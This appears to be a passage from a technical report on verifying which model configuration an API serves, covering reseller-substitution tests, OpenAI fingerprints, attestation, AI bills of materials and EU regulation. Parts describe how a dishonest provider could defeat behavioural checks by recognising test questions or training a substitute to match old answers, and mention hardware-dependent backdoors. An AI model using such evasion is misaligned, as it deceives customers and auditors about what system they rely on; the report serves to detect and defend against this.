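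When the researchers tried the test on resellers, it flagged 12 of 42 endpoints on eleven platforms. Ten of the 12 were labelled Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. Seven platforms sold Opus at two prices. The cheaper version failed the test on five of them, and the more expensive one failed on one. One would expect this pattern if resellers were substituting cheaper models, but Fang and colleagues rightly say that establishing the cause would take independent evidence.

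Some official endpoints also changed. All 16 gave stable answers for seven weeks from March 2026. In the ninth week, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B contradicted its earlier answers on 7.8% of questions, up from 1.7%, and the researchers saw the same shift on its developer's own API. By September, the rate for GLM-5 had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%, while ten other endpoints tested that day stayed consistent. The names had not changed, so anyone who used an old set of questions would have accused an honest GLM-5 reseller of cheating.

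#### Looking for a few odd replies

A reseller that replaces one reply in ten is harder to catch, because the other nine are genuine. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, observe that a different temperature or penalty shifts all of a host's replies together, while substitution adds a few replies that the real model would be unlikely to write.

The tester needs the weights of the claimed model and runs every reply through it. The surprisal s of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, H is the surprisal the model would expect at that position, and σ² is the variance. The score of a whole reply is

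z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

If a 25-token reply has σ = 1 at each token and its tokens are on average 0.8 more surprising than expected, then z = 20 / 5 = 4. For genuine replies, z should stay near zero and exceed 3 in roughly one reply in 700.

A different temperature changes every score, so the tester first finds the temperature at which the batch's average score is closest to zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. The limit on that count comes from running the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, including penalties, a default system prompt and 8-bit or 4-bit weights, and allows for the worst of them. In one setting the limit was 7 replies in 200. If the reseller replaces 10% of replies, about 20 of the 200 come from another model, and the test detects the substitution only if at least eight replies score above 3.

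The false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. If the legitimate configurations had not included the penalties, the test would have flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 26.9% of the time. Even with them, the test flagged one host in 79 to 99% of trials because it openly adds its own system prompt. The table shows how often the test caught an endpoint that claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B but answered 10% of 200 requests with another model.

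| Substitute | Short replies, fixed settings | Long replies, host's default settings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from another company | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 0% |

The last two rows show the same model on two hosts. On long replies, the test detected one host's version 69% of the time and never detected the other's. The developer's default settings probably explain this, since the test detected that second version fairly often when the tester used fixed settings. Differences in how a model is served can therefore hide a substitution as well as look like one.

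#### Which differences should count

Both newer papers report that Gao and colleagues' test did poorly compared with theirs. When Fang and colleagues gave honest endpoints other role prompts, temperatures or reference documents, the test flagged them in 29 of 30 trials. When Mei and colleagues adjusted it to accept all their legitimate configurations, it never detected a 10% substitution. These comparisons are less damning than they sound, because a model told to act as a customer support agent does write differently, and a test for equal distributions should detect the difference.

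| Test | What the tester needs | Differences it accepts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Replies from a trusted copy | fp32 or fp16 weights | Flags honest hosts that use other settings |
| Fang and colleagues | The official API | Anything that leaves the recalled facts alone | Can overlook quantisation and changes of style |
| Mei and colleagues | The model's weights | The configurations in its list | Cannot test closed models, and can miss a close relative |

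Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, compares third-party hosts with its own API without settling what counts as the same model. Its K2 Vendor Verifier tests only tool calling, checking whether the model makes a call when it should and whether the call has the required format. Agents built on Kimi depend on these calls, whatever the host has changed.

### Bound and unbound claims

For safety testing, the difficulty is to know which system a result describes. Ristea and Mavroudis treat a model name as a reference, like a version number or a hash. Let i be the name and c the context in which someone uses it: the time, the region, the type of account. The service then resolves the name to a configuration s:

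r(i; c) = s

A name has referential stability over a set of contexts if it refers to the same configuration in all of them. A hash has this property by construction, but a Git tag has it only as long as nobody moves the tag. Trivy's tags were moved in March 2026.

A claim about a system is bound if the name it uses keeps referring to the same configuration wherever people will rely on the claim, and unbound otherwise. Suppose the kettle shop tests gpt-4o on 1 March and records that it refuses all 50 harmful requests. If the name refers to a different configuration in April, the claim is unbound. It may well still be true, but nobody can check it because the system it describes is no longer available. A researcher who repeats the test in April and gets a different result cannot tell whether the shop made a mistake or the model changed.

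OpenAI's API can return an identifier, system_fingerprint, that might have solved this problem. OpenAI says it identifies the configuration that handled the request, and tells developers to treat a new value as a sign of change. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these values between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names, using the same prompt, settings and account for every request.

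| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Number of different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |

The most common gpt-4.1 fingerprint appeared on 7.2% of requests, so two requests picked at random would match at most 7.2% of the time. A developer who followed OpenAI's advice would therefore see a sign of change on almost every request. Fingerprints were slightly more stable for dated snapshots than for aliases, but still far from stable. They still carried some information. The gpt-4o alias shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two, which fits OpenAI's statement that the alias pointed to that snapshot.

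Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the fingerprint field cannot serve as a stable reference, and the figures support them. However, they analysed the fingerprints and not the replies, so the figures do not show that the model behaved in 223 different ways. By their own definition, a name is unstable only if it leads to materially different configurations. OpenAI has never published exactly what the value means, and many values may differ only in which group of servers handled the request. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025, while the same snapshot returned 129 fingerprints in two months the following spring. This weakly suggests that most new fingerprints involve little change in the output, but the periods differ and Chauvin and colleagues' detection threshold was high.

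The field will not improve, in any case. OpenAI now marks it as deprecated and has left it out of its newer Responses API.

### Attestation and behavioural fingerprinting

Ristea and Mavroudis propose two remedies, attestation and behavioural fingerprinting. With attestation, the hardware would sign each reply with a key tied to hashes of the weights and the serving configuration, so a customer could verify which configuration produced the reply without seeing the weights. This would extend to the whole service the kind of check that NVIDIA's signed reports provide for GPU firmware. With behavioural fingerprinting, an outsider sends test questions and compares the replies with earlier ones, as in the tests described above.

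Attestation is the stronger of the two, because a provider cannot pass it by training a new configuration to give the same answers as the old one. It needs the provider's cooperation, suitable hardware and a key-management system, which AI services do not yet have. The customer also has to trust the provider to set it up honestly. Mathematical proofs of the computation would require less trust, but Chauvin and colleagues note that producing one for a 13-billion-parameter model takes several minutes. An operator can also promise bit-exact replay, which requires control over the hardware and kernels.

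If a provider really runs more than a hundred configurations under one name, as the fingerprint data suggest, attestation would give customers more than a hundred valid hashes. The shop's refusal test would be bound to one of them and so would cover only a small share of its customers' requests. To make attestation useful, a provider would have to run fewer configurations, or test each one and publish a signed list of those that passed. Even so, Claude's users in August 2025 could have learned from attestation only that the configuration had changed, not that the compiler had made a mistake.

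Behavioural fingerprinting can be done now, without anyone's permission, but how well it works depends on the change. Tracking logprobs on an endpoint that received the GPT-4o update of April 2025 would probably have revealed the new weights within a day or two. It would have shown only that the logprobs had shifted, not that the model had started to flatter people. Testing the model with factual questions, such as the boiling points of substances, might have missed the update altogether.

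Ristea and Mavroudis also argue that configurations vary too much for methods that identify a model by its distribution of outputs to work. The evidence for this is weak. They did not test such a method, and logprob tracking went months without flagging OpenAI's normal fluctuation.

A dishonest provider is a more serious problem because it can learn the test questions and either send them to the genuine model or train the new one to give the old answers. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some of the questions so others can repeat the test, and keeping the rest secret and replacing them regularly. If the public questions get the old answers but the secret ones do not, the provider has probably adapted to the test. Producing new questions can be cheap, since Fang and colleagues generated 3,696 for six leading models for $7.07. Their test still worked when they rephrased the questions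 as ordinary requests or sent them one at a time, but they do not claim that it can withstand a reseller that recognises every question.

A small operator is more likely to face routine changes than deliberate deception. To detect routine changes, Chauvin and colleagues suggest using the one-token check as a cheap alarm that prompts a fuller test. The kettle shop could choose a dated snapshot that returns logprobs and run the check every hour for 14 cents a year. It would also keep a fixed set of questions about returns and refunds, with the replies it got at launch. When the alarm goes off, it would send those questions again and have someone read the answers that differ. It should also send them once a month regardless, because a new filter or length limit may not change the first token of a reply.

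## Keeping dependencies identifiable: bills of materials and the law

After the LiteLLM attack of March 2026, any company that used AI software needed to know whether it had version 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 anywhere, including on machines where another package had installed it. With a software bill of materials (SBOM), a company can find out by searching a file. An SBOM lists a program's components and records which of them depend on which. Each entry normally has a name, version, producer, licence, hash and an identifier such as `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.8` that vulnerability databases also use. An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) adds models, datasets and properties such as a model's training and known limitations.

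The list helps only if its author makes it at the right stage. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, tells authors to record whether they made the list before or after the build. A list made beforehand from the requirement `litellm>=1.80` would not show which version the installer fetched on 24 March, but a list of the finished installation would.

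### Two standards and one chatbot

Most SBOMs use SPDX, a Linux Foundation format, or CycloneDX, from the software-security foundation OWASP. Version 3.0.1 of SPDX groups fields by purpose into nine profiles, of which only the Core profile is mandatory. The AI profile adds an entry type called AIPackage, with fields for the model's type, training, limitations and energy consumption. The fields listed in *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, ND-CRANE's guide to the profile, are optional. SPDX's *AI*, the page that defines the profile, sets conditions for conformance only on licences, so a record can conform without describing how the model works. An AI package must have exactly one declared licence, which is the one its publisher states, and exactly one concluded licence, which is the one the record's author believes applies.

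CycloneDX has had a component type for machine-learning models since version 1.5. These components can include a model card, which is a structured description of the model. CycloneDX also has types for devices, drivers and firmware, and a separate section for online services.

Suppose the kettle shop runs its assistant on a rented GPU and sends the hardest questions to a hosted model. The table shows what the shop would record and whether each format has a place for it. The hash and the firmware version are invented.

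| Dependency | The shop's entry | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Qwen3-8B, SHA-256 5d21... | Yes, as an AI package | Yes, as a machine-learning model |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Two files, each with its hash | Only as ordinary files | Only as ordinary files |
| Engine | vLLM 0.10.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Engine settings | Temperature 0.7, prefix caching on | No standard field, but an extension can hold them | No standard field, but free-form properties can hold them |
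| Compiler | The one in PyTorch 2.8.0 | Yes, with its options in the Build profile | Yes, with its options in a section on build steps |
| Driver | NVIDIA 570.26 | Yes | Yes |
| Firmware | VBIOS 96.00.61 | Yes | Yes |
| Accelerator | One H100 with 80 GB | Little more than a name | Yes, as a device |
| Remote endpoint | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 at OpenAI | No | Yes, as a service |

SPDX 3.1 may close the format's gaps in the last two rows. Its first release candidate, published on 26 January, adds profiles for hardware and services (SPDX, 2026). In *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, Bennet (2026) counts 76 types of relationship between entries, up from 59. Bennet co-chairs the group behind the AI and dataset profiles.

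The engine settings are a more awkward gap, because settings caused the largest differences between engines. In CycloneDX, the shop could record them like this:

```
{ "type": "application", "name": "vllm", "version": "0.10.2",
  "properties": [
    { "name": "kettleshop:prefix-caching",     "value": "on"  },
    { "name": "kettleshop:repetition-penalty", "value": "1.0" } ] }
```

The shop made up both property names. Another company's software could display the values but could not determine which of its own settings to compare them with. Researchers' extensions to the formats have the same problem. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) adds the operating system's version and the container's identifier to CycloneDX, and *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) adds the hardware used for development and for inference. Until a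 standard adopts such fields, only the extension's own tools can interpret them reliably.

Bills of materials also have no standard way to record test results. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compares its own list of security evidence with the fields in SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6. Neither format explicitly covers results from backdoor or jailbreak tests, and CycloneDX overlaps less with the list than SPDX does.

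For the hosted model, the shop can enter a name, an address and a provider, but must mark the hash of the weights as unknown. It can't use OpenAI's system_fingerprint instead, because that value changed too often to identify a configuration.

### Official guidance in 2026

The latest official guidance on bills of materials for AI is *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published on 12 May 2026. Italy's cybersecurity agency and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) led the work, and CISA, the agencies of the other G7 countries and the European Commission took part. The guidance is voluntary. The French agency ANSSI expects revisions as the technology changes, according to its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

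The working group lists 50 elements in seven clusters, on top of those for ordinary software:

| Cluster | Elements |
|---|---|
| Metadata (about the record itself) | Author, version, format, format version, signature, tool, tool version, stage of the build, date, dependency relationships |
| System | Name, components, producer, version, date, data flow, data use, inputs and outputs, intended application |
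| Models | Name, identifier, version, date, producer, description, hash, hash algorithm, properties, inputs and outputs, training, licence, references |
| Datasets | Name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistics, sensitivity, dependencies, licence |
| Infrastructure | Software, hardware |
| Security | Controls, compliance, policy, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | Security metrics, operational metrics |

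The guidance has 13 elements for models but only one for all the software needed to run the system, including firmware, libraries, frameworks and runtime environments. Drivers and compilers would fit there, but the guidance doesn't mention them. The hardware element is a link to a separate hardware bill of materials, if one exists, so an operator without one can leave the accelerator out. The tokenizer appears only as an example of input preprocessing, and the engine's settings do not appear. An operator could supply all 50 elements and still lack the information needed to reproduce a reply.

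CISA's guide followed on 29 July 2026, co-signed by agencies from 13 other countries, including BSI. It replaces a 2021 document and covers all software. It specifies 17 data fields, ten of them new, including the component's hash and the SBOM's signature. SBOM authors should now list transitive dependencies to any depth, whereas the 2021 version covered only the top level. They should also issue a new SBOM for every release and state whether each missing value is unknown or withheld. CISA adds no elements for AI and refers readers to the G7 list.

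Under CISA's rules, an SBOM may leave out files that are not code, although it may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. This matters more for AI than for most software, because a chat template or a sampling configuration could be left out even though a change in either can alter every reply.

CISA took the view in 2023 that SBOMs should include AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). BSI (2024) describes its own technical guideline on SBOMs, TR-03183-2, as a recommendation to manufacturers.

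### How complete the records are

Most model publishers do not write AI-BOMs, so researchers have tried to generate them. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran OWASP's generator on every public Hugging Face model with more than 100 downloads. This produced 97,940 usable records in CycloneDX format, with an average completeness score of 54.31 out of 100.

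| Field | Share of records that had it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Type of tokenizer | 61.65% |
| Link to source code | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The score makes the records look better than they are. Every record got 20 points for required fields, such as the format's name and a serial number, that the generator can fill in automatically, and no record scored below 46.6. The averages for the five categories add up to 57.0 points. Most records seem to have received a 5% penalty for missing important fields, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between that total and the average overall score.

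The zero for intended use is probably due more to the generator than to the publishers. Some of the 97,940 models almost certainly came with a statement of what they were for, and seven descriptive fields were empty in every record. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction rules may affect which fields appear, so the figures for datasets and limitations could also be too low. The publishers' documentation clearly matters too, because models with a research paper had better records than those without.

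A complete record does not mean that a model is trustworthy. The 269 highest-scoring records were mostly for well-known model families and repackaged or compressed versions of them, and anyone who repackages a model can add a backdoor.

Records made during training look better. *AIGen* (2026) connects a generator to the training scripts and uses a language model to write the descriptive fields. Its developers rated 91% of 124 fields in eight open-source projects perfect or good, but they were rating their own tool. The method also needs the training scripts, which somebody who downloads a finished model doesn't have. For models from outside suppliers, *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) reports that automatic collection at a large software company filled 40% of the fields.

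Tools for ordinary SBOMs are older but still miss a lot. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that two popular tools, Syft and Trivy, covered 43.78% and 32.71% of the dependencies in JavaScript projects, but 100% and 83.85% in Rust projects. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026), every tool was less than 20% accurate on suppliers and licences, often because the projects had poor metadata. SBOM tools are also dependencies worth listing, since attackers compromised Trivy to reach LiteLLM.

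Tools that list more components are not always more accurate. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) compared tools' output with hand-compiled lists. GitHub's tool reported more components than Microsoft's in Python and Java projects, but Microsoft's was more accurate in both. The Python result matters most for AI systems, because much of the software around AI models uses Python. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) points out that researchers have no agreed standard for what a complete list would contain. Some of the measured gaps may therefore come from different definitions of a component.

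The shop can do better than these averages because it controls its own installation. It can generate the list from the finished container, then add the driver, firmware and settings from its machines' output. Even a plain text file with those details would be more complete than what many researchers publish about their experiments, since they often don't name the engine.

### Signed models and build provenance

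A bill of materials is a set of claims, and anyone who can edit the file can change them. Signatures deal with part of this problem. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a specification called OpenSSF Model Signing, which works as follows:

1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the tokenizer, chat template and configuration.
2. It puts the hashes into a single list, called a manifest.
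3. It signs the manifest, either with a stored key or through Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an account instead of a long-lived key.
4. The customer's program recomputes the hashes and checks both the signature and the identity of the signer.

If somebody edits the chat template after the publisher has signed, step 4 fails. A hash of the weights alone would still match.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project, covers how a package was built. Its main document is the provenance, a record of which build service made the package and from which source code. Build level 1 requires the provenance to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps, so a poisoned scanner running in the build could not forge the record.

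Signatures and provenance records do not show that the files are harmless. An attacker who alters an image model so that it fails on one type of GPU can sign the altered files, and the signature will be valid, so the customer has to know which signer to expect. Valid provenance does not guarantee safety either, since LiteLLM's malicious October release came from the project's real pipeline. A signature on a model also covers only the files in its folder, not the engine, driver or chip that will run them.

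Signatures on bills of materials have the same limit. CISA explains that a signature assures the recipient of who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but accuracy and completeness need separate checks. An attacker may be able to cause errors deliberately. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of research, describes attacks in which a crafted project file confuses the tool that generates the bill of materials, so the supplier would unknowingly sign a false list.

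*AIBoMGen* (2026) extends provenance to training. Its platform runs the training job, hashes the files, records the environment and signs the AI-BOM. The signature shows that the training took place on that platform and that nobody altered the record afterwards. Developers cannot run their own code during training, because it could falsify the record. The system is a prototype, and a laboratory that rewrites its training code every week would find its restrictions hard to accept.

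### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act does not require a software bill of materials, but some of its documentation rules require some of the same information. These rules apply mainly to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. A shop's chatbot that answers questions about kettles is not high-risk, but a system that uses the same model to rank job applicants normally is.

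Article 11 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and supplies or uses it under its own name, to write technical documentation before the system goes into use and to keep it up to date. Annex IV sets out the contents. Among them are:

- the versions of relevant software and firmware, and any requirements about updating them;
- the hardware on which the provider intends the system to run;
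- how the software components fit together, and how the system interacts with outside hardware and software;
- any pre-trained systems or tools from third parties, and how the provider used or changed them;
- changes that the provider plans in advance, and those it makes over the system's life.

Annex IV does not explain which software is "relevant". Because an engine's defaults can change a model's answers so much, a cautious provider would list the engine, its settings and the driver. A good AI-BOM would include much of this information. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that the voluntary G7 guidance could help companies meet at least some of the Act's obligations.

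Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies tools, services or components for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. The developers of vLLM and PyTorch therefore don't need such an agreement, but a company that sells access to a hosted model does. The agreement is the natural place to require notice before the supplier changes the model or the way it runs.

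Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies building on those models documentation that includes the versions of software relevant to using them. Many openly released models are exempt.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported that month. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

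### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires component lists for "products with digital elements", meaning software and connected devices on the EU market. The Act would cover a kettle with a built-in voice assistant, along with any remote service that the manufacturer designed for the kettle and that the kettle cannot work without. It generally does not cover a chatbot on a shop's website.

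The manufacturer must draw up an SBOM, in a common machine-readable format, that lists at least the product's top-level dependencies. This is much less than CISA recommends, and for an AI product it could leave out most of the software that determines the numerical result. If the assistant depends directly on vLLM, for example, the SBOM could list vLLM but omit PyTorch and the kernel libraries. The manufacturer need not publish the SBOM. As BSI explained before the law was adopted, the manufacturer uses it internally to manage vulnerabilities and gives it to the supervising authority on request.

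The Act also sets deadlines for reporting:

| What the manufacturer must send about an actively exploited vulnerability | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An early warning | 24 hours after learning of it |
| A fuller notification | 72 hours after learning of it |
| A final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |

Reports of severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, and the final report is due a month after the notification. These reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover products already on the market. The SBOM and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

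The Act concerns security, so it doesn't require anyone to report a new default temperature or a different order of addition. The AI Act covers accuracy, but mainly in high-risk systems, so neither law seems to oblige anyone to tell the kettle shop that an update has changed its assistant's answers.

### Can a driver update be a substantial modification?

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change made after the system's release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

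The definition does not exclude libraries or drivers, because it depends on a change's effect rather than the type of component. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives a change of operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance. Accuracy is one of the requirements, and Article 15 makes providers declare an accuracy level in the instructions for use, so a measured loss of accuracy would be direct evidence of an effect on compliance. The table applies the definition to changes measured in earlier experiments, assuming each happened unplanned in a high-risk system.

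| Change | Measured effect | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA 12.8 to 12.9 on an A100 | No difference in internal values | No |
| FlashInfer instead of FlashAttention in vLLM | Text changed in 55% of answers, accuracy differed by six questions in 256 | Probably not, if accuracy stays at the declared level |
| An engine that adds a repetition penalty of 1.1 | Up to 11.67 points lost on mathematics problems | Quite possibly |
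| Evo 2 moved from an H100 to an RTX 5070 Ti | Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 25.7% | Yes |

This is an interpretation of the text, not settled law. The duties are not yet in force, so no authority can have decided such a case, and the Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on the question.

Providers can avoid much of the uncertainty by planning for updates in the original assessment. A hiring tool's documentation might allow any driver release if the score on 500 sample applications stays within two points and the gap in selection rates between groups stays below a stated limit. An update that met both conditions would be a planned change; otherwise, the provider would need to roll it back or do a new assessment. The provider would also have to keep a fixed test set and run it after each update.

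The rule can also shift responsibility to a customer. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties. A hospital might become the provider of a system it bought if it moved the system to an unsupported GPU and this made it less accurate than declared, even if the hospital had not changed the model.

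Operators should install security fixes quickly but also test them first, which takes time. The recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act exclude security updates from its own definition of substantial modification if they leave the product's purpose unchanged. Recital 128 of the AI Act makes no such exception. A provider of a high-risk system would therefore do well to include security updates in its plan, with a short test that it can run the same day.

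### Objections to the lists

Critics of bills of materials argue that they go out of date almost at once. A single engine release can contain hundreds of code changes, and a driver can change without anyone touching the application. Supporters reply that the build system can generate a new list automatically with each release, as CISA recommends. That works better for software the operator installs than for hosted services. For hosted services, CISA concedes that frequent deliveries could overwhelm both sides and suggests that the service supply a snapshot through an API. The shop could also store the hash of its current list beside each reply in its logs, which would let it trace a complaint to a particular configuration even months later.

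Listing hosted components is harder to justify, because a customer cannot list what the provider keeps secret. The best argument for including them is that an entry marked "unknown" or "withheld" tells the customer which parts need testing from outside. CISA says organisations may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential data. However, a small company has little power to insist on more, and the supplier agreements in the AI Act help only providers of high-risk systems.

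Some companies also fear that a detailed list would help attackers find systems with known flaws. The usual reply for ordinary software is that attackers can often identify versions by probing a system, or attack without knowing the version, while defenders without a list lose time finding out where they are vulnerable. This reply is weaker for backdoors that depend on the GPU or compiler, because a complete AI-BOM would reveal which GPU and compiler the target uses. Companies can limit the risk by giving the full list only to customers and authorities, which both CISA's guidance and the Cyber Resilience Act allow.
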